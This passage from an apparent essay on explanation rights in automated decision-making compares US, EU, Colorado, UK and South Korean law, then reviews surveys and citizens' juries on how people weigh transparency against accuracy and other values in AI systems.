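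The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These methods can give different results. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her credit history and 20 for her income, while people who only just passed averaged 18 and 24, and all applicants averaged 20 and 32. Compared with those who only just passed, her largest shortfall is in credit history, at 8 points. Compared with all applicants, it is in income, at 12 points. If the notice had room for only one reason, the lender could lawfully give either.

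### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado has tried to extend this kind of duty well beyond credit. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to give reasons for adverse decisions and to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

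The law applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome, so a human recruiter's involvement would not exclude Nora from its protection. The deployer has to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. On request, she can get instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data, and a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

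The statute does not require the deployer to tell her the principal reasons for the outcome, but the Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would. Much of their wording follows Regulation B, including the ban on citing internal standards, but other parts go further. If a reason rests on an inference, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it, for example by telling an applicant that the system inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and location. If a reason rests on a score, she would be entitled to the number.

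The August draft also has an odd gap. In one of its examples, an employer uses a system to choose 10 of 87 candidates for interview, drawing on a background report from an outside agency. Federal law already requires the employer to tell the other 77 that it used such a report, and the draft accepts that notice if it adds information about the system and the candidates' rights. But the federal notice need not include the employer's reasons, whereas an employer that buys no background report has to state the principal ones. So whether Nora learned why she lost the job could depend on whether company X had bought a report on her.

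Colorado takes the approach to trade secrets that the European judges struck down in Austria. A deployer never has to disclose a trade secret, but it must tell the person that it is withholding something. Brazil's data protection law lets a company keep its secrets, but the national authority can then audit the system for discrimination. All three jurisdictions recognise an interest in both explanation and secrecy, but they disagree about which should take priority.

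The rules were still contested in late 2026. The department issued an interim draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that several provisions went beyond the statute and were not feasible. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two allied organisations asked for stronger rules. California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says the two have "vastly different thresholds".

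### Britain and South Korea

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may consider the ruling in CK's case but do not have to follow it.

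South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring and loan screening. Operators have to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. The outline of the training data is a design explanation, and it could show Nora that the system had learned only from applicants under 24. In Colorado, the developer has to describe the training data to the company that uses the system, but the company does not have to pass that description on to Nora.

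The Korean duty applies only as far as explanation is technically possible. A company with an opaque system could therefore argue that it has explained as much as anyone can. The European judges ruled out complexity as an excuse, and under Colorado's August draft, a deployer who cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply. Those rules may force the company to stop using the system for decisions it must explain.

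| Law | Who explains, and to whom | What the explanation must contain | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The controller, to someone subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | To contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to someone adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | To exercise legal rights |
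| US Regulation B | The lender, to a refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | To deter discrimination and correct mistakes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The deployer, to someone with an adverse outcome | The decision and the system's role; under the August draft rules, also the principal reasons | To correct data and obtain human review |
| UK Act of 2025 | The controller, to someone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | To contest the decision |
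| South Korean AI Basic Act | The operator, to the people affected | The result, main criteria and an outline of the training data, as far as technically possible | To make high-impact AI safe and trustworthy |

### Can current methods produce these explanations?

A lender that uses a simple points-based scorecard can read the reasons for a decision directly from it. Lenders and employers that use more complex models usually need a second program to work out the reasons, and research from 2026 suggests that its answers may not always meet the legal standard.

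The laws call for different facts about the model, and a method that finds one kind may miss another. The loan refusal notice that Shanklin and colleagues analysed lists late payments, which add 3 to the applicant's risk score, and recent inquiries, which add 2.5. It omits a short credit history and heavy use of credit, which add 4 only when they occur together. Suppose these amounts make up the whole score of 9.5 and the bank refuses anyone above 6. Correcting only the late payments would lower the score to 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would lower it to 7, so the bank would still refuse her. Correcting either omitted factor would lower it to 5.5, and she would get the loan.

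Under Regulation B, the bank can reasonably argue that it named the principal reasons. But CK could not have learned from the same notice which change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank could list all four factors here, but that wouldn't work for a model with dozens. Software that satisfies an American regulator may therefore have to run a different calculation for a European customer.

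The requirement to describe what was "actually applied" is even harder to meet. If Babic and colleagues are right that methods such as LIME produce rationalisations, a LIME report does not describe the procedure applied to the applicant, however clear she finds it. A counterfactual has an advantage because the company can test it exactly by changing one fact, running the real model again and seeing whether the output changes. But the test shows only that the change would have mattered, not how the model weighed everything else.

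Employers that screen applications with a language model face a more basic difficulty, because the model can give a fluent, plain-language explanation of Nora's low ranking that misses what influenced it. An employer that copied this explanation into a letter could not be sure it met the accuracy requirement in Colorado's August draft. The employer could test the explanation by removing the career gap from Nora's CV and running the ranking again, preferably many times, since these models can give different answers to the same question.

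Better explanation methods would not meet every need, because the law does not require some of what people need to know. Kolarova and Schmude argue that people who want to contest a decision need its justification. Under the official guidelines that the European judges relied on, controllers should provide the rationale behind a decision "or the criteria relied on" in reaching it. A company can meet the second option by naming the career gap, without saying why it thinks career gaps should count.

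### Agreement or authority?

Legislators in the EU, the United States and South Korea have all concluded, despite their different legal traditions, that people are owed some explanation when a machine helps to reject them. Colorado's second attempt at a law is perhaps the best evidence of this agreement. Republican and Democratic senators sponsored the new bill, which dropped the duty to prevent discrimination but kept a duty to explain. They apparently agreed that applicants should be told about the system's role, even though they could not agree on what a fair system must achieve.

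However, some of the similarity between the laws comes from copying, as it does among the voluntary principles. The British rules descend from the GDPR, and Colorado's draft borrows from Regulation B. The laws also agree less on more specific questions. They differ on whether complexity is an excuse, who may see a trade secret, and whether a person should learn the main reasons for a decision or what would have changed it.

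The law settles disagreements on those questions by authority. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain CK's score whether or not its managers accept the judges' view of trade secrets. The Chamber of Commerce and EPIC could likewise end up complying with the same Colorado rule, or living under it, without changing their minds about what it should have been. This way of settling disputes helps a designer in Vienna who needs to know what to build, because a judge can tell her even when the public is divided. It does require people to accept the court's right to decide, but they can agree on that procedure and still disagree deeply about fairness, privacy and secrecy.

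Law is also a poor guide to what the public values, because organised groups do much of the arguing over its details. The written comments on Colorado's rules came from a business federation and from privacy and consumer advocates, who may not want the same things as a rejected applicant. Researchers have tried to find out what people want by asking them directly.

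## Do different groups and countries rank the values alike?

Most surveys about values in AI cover AI systems in general, and few cover explanations. The general surveys show how much people care about transparency compared with values such as fairness, privacy or safety. They also give some idea of which worries people would expect an explanation to address.

### The public and the people who build AI

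*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed three groups in the United States: 743 members of the public, sampled to match the census; 755 crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks such as labelling data for AI systems; and 175 AI practitioners. Removing everyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 people, respectively.

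The participants first picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems in general. They then rated how important particular values were in settings such as a clinic diagnosing disease or a bank predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflict. For example, collecting less sensitive data might protect privacy but make a system's predictions less accurate.

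In the representative sample, 76% of respondents put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. Practitioners also rated the values as less important on average.

Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public over fairness. Among the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and liberals in general were more likely to choose fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the profession.

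The groups agreed more about how to resolve conflicts between values than about which values belonged in the top five. All three put safety above transparency and autonomy, and majorities put privacy above both performance and fairness. People were most divided over fairness versus performance, with the representative sample split almost evenly. Liberals were more likely than others to choose fairness over performance, but people who had experienced discrimination were not.

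These results are only a rough guide to Nora's case. Respondents put safety above transparency, which suggests that people would accept less openness where openness is dangerous, but nobody is in danger if Nora learns that her career gap lowered her score. Her wish to see Aron's file sets transparency against privacy, a pair the survey did not include. The closest pair was fairness against privacy, where most people would presumably have sided with Aron. But that question was about developers, who may need more sensitive data to make a system fair, not about one applicant reading another's CV.

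The ranking also changed with the setting. Participants favoured performance over fairness for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, but the reverse for bank loans and advertising. So even one person may have no general ranking of the two.

Jakesch and colleagues warn against deriving an "ought" from an "is". The fact that most people put safety above autonomy does not prove that developers should. They suggest using such results more modestly, to ask practitioners to justify going against a widely held preference.

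### An average that nobody holds

If researchers ask about values one at a time, people tend to approve of all of them. A conjoint survey instead presents packages of features, so people have to weigh one feature against another. *Artificial intelligence ethics by design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2022) used this method with 1,099 Germans, who rated eight versions of a system for detecting tax fraud on a seven-point scale. One version satisfied all seven principles in the study, and each of the others satisfied some and violated the rest. One of the principles, explainability, meant that anyone the system flagged would get a generally understandable account of why.

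On average, accountability raised approval by 0.80 points, fairness, security and privacy by 0.66 each, accuracy by 0.64 and explainability by 0.57. Machine autonomy, meaning no human supervises the system, raised it the least, by 0.32. Kieslich and colleagues describe the principles as more or less equally important to the German public.

That sounds like a consensus, but an average can look balanced when no individual's view is. Suppose three people each divide 100 points between three values:

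| | Fairness | Privacy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Ben | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Clara | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Average | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Ana, Ben and Clara don't care equally about all three values, though the average makes it look as if they do. A company that relied on the average and had to sacrifice one value might pick privacy, since its average is no higher than the others, and Ben would lose most of what he cares about.

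The German data showed a similar pattern. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the respondents into five groups by their preferences. The table shows how each group rated two of the eight systems. System G offered security, accountability and privacy, while system H offered fairness, accountability and accuracy. Both had human supervision, and neither explained its decisions. The bottom row weights the groups by size.

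| Group | Share | What mattered to them | System G | System H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically concerned | 31.4% | All seven principles | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| Indifferent | 24.3% | Nothing much | 3.21 | 3.38 |
| Safety concerned | 15.2% | Privacy, security, accountability | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Fairness concerned | 15.1% | Fairness, accuracy, accountability | 2.42 | 4.52 |
| Human in the loop | 14.0% | Human supervision | 4.56 | 3.79 |
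| Everyone | 100% | | 3.11 | 3.09 |

The safety-concerned group preferred system G by 1.7 points, while the fairness-concerned group preferred system H by 2.1. The two systems are practically tied overall, so a government that read only that result would conclude that it could build either.

The largest group is harder to interpret than its label suggests. Its members gave the system that satisfied all seven principles an average of 6.34 and every other system, each of which satisfied exactly three, about 2. They may value all seven equally, or they may dislike any system that fails on something, in which case they have no ranking. The choice of systems also makes the result for machine autonomy doubtful. The only system that satisfied all the other principles also ran without human supervision, so people who liked it for its other qualities would have seemed to like its autonomy too.

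The groups also depend on the researchers' choices. The statistics supported either five groups or eleven, and the researchers chose five because they were easier to interpret. They also dropped 104 people who gave all eight systems the same rating, since the method cannot estimate anything from identical answers. If those people were indifferent, indifferent people would be the largest group, at about 31%.

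### Comparing countries

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* reports a choice experiment on 11 published ethical principles with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants chose 11 times between two AI systems, each of which displayed four of the principles. Some participants imagined a medical diagnosis, some a loan application and some a course taught by AI.

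Privacy ranked first overall, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Solidarity and sustainability ranked last, but the preferences were weak. In the statistical model, a system displaying a principle with weight *b* has a probability of e^*b* / (e^*b* + 1) of being preferred to an otherwise identical system displaying solidarity. That probability is about 56% for privacy (*b* = 0.226) and 54% for transparency (*b* = 0.155).

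The weights given to privacy and avoiding harm differed most between countries. Privacy had a weight of 0.372 in Australia and 0.076 in China, and avoiding harm had a weight of 0.361 in Australia and 0.039 in China. Chinese participants gave the most weight to justice and fairness, followed by transparency. The weight for transparency varied less, at 0.216 in Australia and 0.126 in China, and did not differ significantly from the overall figure in any country.

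This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing explanations for several countries. But each national sample had only 150 to 246 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform and were on average nearly ten years younger than the Americans, and either fact could explain some of the contrast.

A further analysis sorted the participants into four groups, as the German researchers had done. The largest, 47% of the sample, showed no clear preference for anything except responsibility. The researchers call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that this group trusts institutions to oversee AI. That is possible, but almost random clicking would have produced much the same pattern, and the only attention check came at the beginning. Still, both studies found a large group with no strong priorities,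 so designers should probably not assume that everyone ranks the values.

The effect of the setting looks better supported. Justice and fairness became the most important principle for loans, and avoiding harm gained weight in medicine. Jakesch and colleagues had also found that people favoured fairness over performance in banking but not in medicine. So an explanation of a loan refusal should probably help the applicant judge whether the bank treated her fairly, while a patient may care more about how often the system makes dangerous mistakes.

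Patients in many countries seem to want explanations. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. The patients generally preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead decisions, although attitudes varied with social background. The hospitals surveyed whoever was available, so the results cannot show what share of any country's patients holds these views. *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* reports that heart patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had similarly high expectations of transparency, though those of the Dutch patients were slightly lower.

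General attitudes to AI differ more than this. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveys attitudes to using language models for emotional support in seven countries. The British were the most positive on all three measures of attitude, followed by the Americans. The Germans, French, Spanish and Italians were less positive, and the Dutch were the least positive. Emotional support is a narrow topic, and heart patients are not the general public. But if the pattern holds more widely, the British and the Germans can feel differently about AI and still expect about the same openness from it.

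Enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to make people less demanding. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Americans were more supportive than Germans of adjusting AI outputs to make them accurate, unbiased and safe. The gap was largest for accuracy (0.82) and smallest for safety (0.26). The two countries differ mainly in how strongly people support these aims, and could still rank them in the same order. The study attributes the gap to Americans' greater exposure to AI, but a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of other differences between them.

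Governments' positions on AI don't reliably reflect what their citizens want. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people in six countries were far less enthusiastic about deregulating AI than the governments promoting it.

Nationality is not a reliable guide to an individual's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports on nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of a series of prompts, participants chose their favourite of four AI responses. Three of the responses reflected different positions on scales that social scientists use to compare cultures, such as traditional against secular values. In every country, participants' scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people were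 towards each extreme, so a company that adapted its explanations to the average Brazilian would misjudge many Brazilians.

### Do cultures differ in the explanations they want?

Research on AI explanations has mostly ignored this question. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to 2022 that tested AI explanations on people, and found no sign in 93.7% of them that the researchers had considered cultural differences. Only 107 studies reported where their participants came from, and 81.3% of those had exclusively Western samples. Most of the 107 still drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general.

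Peters and Carman distinguish between internalist and externalist explanations of behaviour. Internalist explanations refer to what is inside a person, such as beliefs, desires or character, while externalist ones refer to circumstances, duties and social norms. If a nurse helps a patient, for instance, an internalist explanation is that she wanted to help, and an externalist one is that looking after patients is her job. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to give internalist explanations, while people in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often give externalist ones.

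AI explanations can be internalist or externalist. An internalist explanation of a diagnosis would describe what the classifier "thinks" or how confident it is. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024) gives an externalist alternative: the patient has a fever, a sore throat and a headache, and the classifier learned from diagnostic criteria under which these symptoms count as flu. Of the 206 studies, 88.8% focused on internalist explanations, and only seven considered explanations that cite things like social rules or functions.

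For Nora, an internalist explanation might be that the system was confident she would leave within a year. An externalist explanation might be that the company gave the system the task of finding people who stay, so short stays count against a candidate. The externalist explanation is close to a design explanation, and it would help her contest the decision whatever her culture.

It is unclear whether people in different cultures would prefer different versions. Peters and Carman acknowledge that none of the 206 studies compared reactions to the two, and they warn that sorting the world into individualist and collectivist cultures risks stereotyping the people in both. People also may not explain software the way they explain a nurse's behavior. *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect differences. Any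 event has many causes, an explanation has to select a few, and social and cultural background influences which ones people pick. Ahn et al. (2025) add that individual traits matter too, including decision-making style.

In its review of earlier work, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI are scarce and that most of the available evidence concerns attitudes and trust. So nobody can yet say with much confidence whether an explanation that satisfies a rejected applicant in Ohio would also satisfy one in Seoul.

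### The same ranking with different meanings

Surveys that give participants a list of values also define those values for them. Jakesch and colleagues gave participants a short definition of each value and say they did not study how different groups interpret the values. To find out what people mean by a value, researchers have to let them use their own words.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied 1,500 answers in which English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described how a language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Many of those who asked for truth just wanted "facts". Others wanted claims that experts agree on, every side of an argument, or things that are true but unpopular. These requests can conflict, because experts reject some unpopular views.

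Interpretability, the value closest to explanation, appeared in 19% of the answers. But most of the people who mentioned it wanted concise or simple language, and only some wanted the model to be open about its methods or sources. A bank could meet the first request by rewriting its refusal letters in plain English, without adding any reasons.

Just 2% asked for privacy, which had come first in the four-country experiment. The questions were different, and people may worry less about privacy when they imagine instructing a chatbot than when they imagine applying for a loan. They may also value privacy but not think of it unless it is on a list. Either way, a low rank in one survey is poor evidence that people don't care about a value.

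It can even be hard to tell which value a person has in mind. When a second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, the two coders agreed only moderately (a score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They interpreted categories such as helpfulness and customisation differently, though they used the same definitions.

Meanings can vary between countries as well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the Global AI Dialogues, a project in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to refer to the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a Brazilian respondent defined culture as tradition expressed through music, art and customs, while a Cameroonian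 respondent defined it as attitudes that people pass down without questioning them. If a company promised explanations that respect local culture, these two people would understand the promise differently.

Differences in meaning can therefore look like differences in ranking. Chinese participants may have given privacy little weight because they care less about it, or because the short description made them think of something else. The researchers checked the wording by having the translations translated back into English, but this cannot show whether people associate the same situations with the same words.

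Readers can just as easily mistake matching rankings for agreement. In the German survey, fairness meant that the system would not systematically disadvantage any group. The recruiter and the regulator in Nora's case could both rank that first, but because they measure fairness differently, they would expect the company's explanation to report different numbers.

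## Will people give up accuracy for an explanation?

A hiring model that people can follow may make more mistakes than one they can't. Company X, for example, might have to choose between a simple system that would let it fully explain Nora's rejection to her and an opaque one that would wrongly reject fewer candidates. Researchers in Britain, Denmark and the United States have asked members of the public about versions of this choice, and the results seem to contradict each other.

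### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence over several days, deliberates and votes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in early 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme instead of through the usual court process.

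For each use, the jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could know which facts affected its output but not how. System C was a deep learning system that was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| System | Stroke | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
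|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: below expert accuracy, full explanation | 0 | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| B: expert accuracy, partial explanation | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| C: above expert accuracy, no explanation | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |

In the medical cases, the jurors expected accuracy to save lives and prevent wasted kidneys. They thought a patient mainly needs to know that a kidney is available, and someone in Coventry compared this to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order of the balls. In recruitment, they saw less to be accurate about, because there isn't necessarily one best person for a job. They also thought rejected candidates could use feedback to improve. In criminal justice, one juror doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend, and another wrote that accuracy mattered less because the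 data were "so subjective anyway".

That last comment is about what accuracy means, as well as how much it matters. Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had a stroke, but a recruitment system's accuracy can only be checked against some record of who did well, such as past managers' ratings. Jurors who distrust that record lose little if the system matches it less closely.

The two juries voted similarly on everything except recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. The combined 56% for system B comes mostly from Coventry. The juries differed even though they had heard the same presentations and worked with the same facilitators, so a third jury might have voted differently again. System B would also have disappointed Nora, because she could have learned from it that the length of her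 past jobs mattered, but not whether staying longer would have helped.

Many jurors valued explanations but were willing to give them up. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, yet 33 voted for system C. At least ten jurors therefore did both.

Most jurors also accepted a general rule that automated decisions need no explanation where people would not usually explain theirs, according to *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a summary from HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester. The rule fits stroke diagnosis but is awkward for recruitment. Many employers reject applicants without giving reasons, but 24 of the 36 jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important there.

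The choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a Stroke Association support worker. In the other two cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from a rejected applicant. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that other metrics and forms of explanation might have changed the findings. For example, the jurors could not choose system C with a counterfactual explanation.

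A hospital could reasonably cite these votes to support using an unexplained stroke system, if the system really was more accurate than specialists. But only a quarter of the jurors wanted an unexplained hiring system, so an employer could not cite the votes to support using one.

### A Danish survey with the opposite result

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues ran a conjoint survey of 1,027 people, a sample designed to represent Danish adults. Each respondent chose 12 times between three AI systems for hospitals, or "none of these". The systems differed in six features. From the choices, the researchers estimated a score for each level of each feature and a percentage weight for each feature.

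| Feature | Weight | Highest-scoring level | Lowest-scoring level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | 46.8% | Physician (1.900) | System (−1.900) |
| Explanation | 27.3% | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | No explanation (−0.836) |
| Testing for biased decisions | 14.8% | Tested (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) |
| Performance | 6.6% | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | As good as a physician (−0.319) |
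| Type of decision | 3.0% | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (−0.123) |
| Severity of disease | 1.5% | Less severe disease only (0.060) | Severe disease too (−0.060) |

Adding up the scores shows how people would trade one feature for another. A system that only matches a physician, but is as explainable as a physician, scores −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787. A system that is significantly better than a physician but offers no explanation scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. If the two systems were otherwise identical, a person with these average scores who had to choose between them would have about an 80% probability of choosing the explainable one, based on the difference of 1.356 and the same formula as in the four-country experiment.

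Ploug and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot dismiss a transparency requirement by arguing that the public cares only about performance. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a similar result from a conjoint survey in dermatology, in which patients gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to diagnostic accuracy (20.6%).

### Wanting an explanation and giving it up

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with a total of 2,475 people. In the first three, people rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately", for uses ranging from reviewing parole to organising photographs. The average rating on a five-point scale was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. Ratings were higher when the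 stakes were high and when the system allocated something scarce. A fourth study confirmed both effects by varying the stakes and scarcity within the same scenario.

The last three studies introduced accuracy as a factor. All three used the same five decisions, about vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights.

| Study | Participants | Task | Average result |
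|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | 261 Americans, representative sample | Rate the importance of explanation for models that are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate | At least 3.72 out of 5 at every level, slightly lower for more accurate models |
| 3B | 112 American online workers | Move a slider between accuracy and explanation | −0.36 (0 is neutral and negative numbers favour accuracy) |
| 3C | 1,344 Americans, representative sample | Use the same slider, with only one combination of stakes and scarcity per person | −0.32 |

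People moved the slider further towards accuracy when the stakes were high, by 0.42 in Study 3B and 0.28 in Study 3C. So they wanted explanations most in the same cases where they were most willing to give them up for accuracy. These preferences are compatible. If a flu is deadly, it matters more that the system gives the vaccine to the right people and also that someone can check how it chose them, but the first may gain more importance than the second.

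The preference for accuracy was weaker than the paper's title suggests. The published statistics imply that the averages in Studies 3B and 3C were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, so many individual answers probably favoured explanation. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in Study 3C "extremely small". They also concede that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have inflated its appeal. The slider also favoured accuracy, because the system at the explanation end was "not at all accurate" and therefore useless. Given that bias, it is a little surprising that the average stayed so close to the middle.

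The studies show that designers should not sacrifice accuracy just because people rate explanations as important. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them what they would give up for it.

### Why the answers differ

The Danish respondents and the British jurors had different options. Ploug and colleagues left out systems that perform worse than physicians, because they thought health professionals would resist such systems and people in some countries might challenge them in court. The Danish respondents therefore had no option like system A. The jurors could not choose the combination that did so well in Denmark, a physician's accuracy with a physician's level of explanation, because system B offered only a partial explanation.

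The closest comparison between the Danish survey and the juries is system B against system C. The Danish survey had a middle level of explanation, "not as explainable as physician's decision", with a score of −0.270. If system B belongs at that level, its Danish score is −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589, while system C's is −0.569, so the Danes would have been almost evenly divided between them. The jurors preferred C to B by 31 votes to 5 for stroke and 33 to 2 for kidneys. That is still a big difference, but the results contradict each other less than the Danish weights suggest.

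The weights depend on which levels the survey includes. A feature's weight is the gap between the scores for its best and worst levels, as a share of the total of these gaps for all features. In the table of Danish scores, the gap for performance is 0.586 and all six gaps add up to 7.898, so performance has a weight of about 7%. If the survey had also included a system worse than a physician, and people with the same preferences had scored it 2 points below "as good as a physician", the weight would have been about 26% for performance and 20% for explanation.

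Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 studies that used such choices. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. Explainability came first in only one, a South African survey, and last in a survey of Chinese patients.

Responsibility probably matters too. The Danish respondents could ask separately for a physician to be responsible, and they cared about this more than anything else. People who expect a physician to catch the system's errors have less reason to insist on extra accuracy. The jurors did not have that option, so only the system's accuracy or its explanation could protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

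The jurors had also heard five days of evidence and argument, while the Danes had read a short introduction. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. At least 18 of those 23 must have voted for the unexplained stroke system. Some may have changed their minds during the week, and others may have disliked automation in general but accepted it for strokes.

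The stakes explain only part of the difference. A stroke or a failed transplant can kill, whereas the Danes were mostly choosing a system for unspecified illnesses. But a decision about an offender is also serious, and the jurors leaned towards explanation in that case.

For a hospital, the two results are more compatible than they look. Only one of the 72 jury votes on medical uses went to system A, which suggests that a hospital shouldn't accept a system that is worse than doctors just because it explains itself well. The Danish scores suggest that it shouldn't give up good explanations for more accuracy once a system is as good as a doctor. The results don't show what to do when the explanations are only partial and the extra accuracy is large. A hospital in that position would have to tell its own patients how large the gain is and ask them which they prefer.

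### Choosing a system for other people, and for oneself

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, put the juries' question to a larger group in 2025. Their 468 participants, mostly British, each imagined choosing one of three systems for an organisation in a single setting. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and not transparent. The odds of favouring accuracy in medicine were about 1.9 times those in hiring or lending, and 1.7 times those in criminal justice.

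As with the juries, people favored accuracy more in medicine, but the difference was much smaller. For participants who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, the published model implies that about 41% would choose the most accurate system in medicine and 27% in hiring. It also implies that about a quarter would choose the 75% accurate system in medicine, although no juror chose system A for stroke. The medical case was an eye disease, which may have seemed less urgent than a stroke. The setting and the other conditions Hunsicker and colleagues varied explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so people disagreed widely within each setting.

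In the study closest to Nora's case, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose eight times between two hiring systems that might one day evaluate them.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
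| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human re-reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

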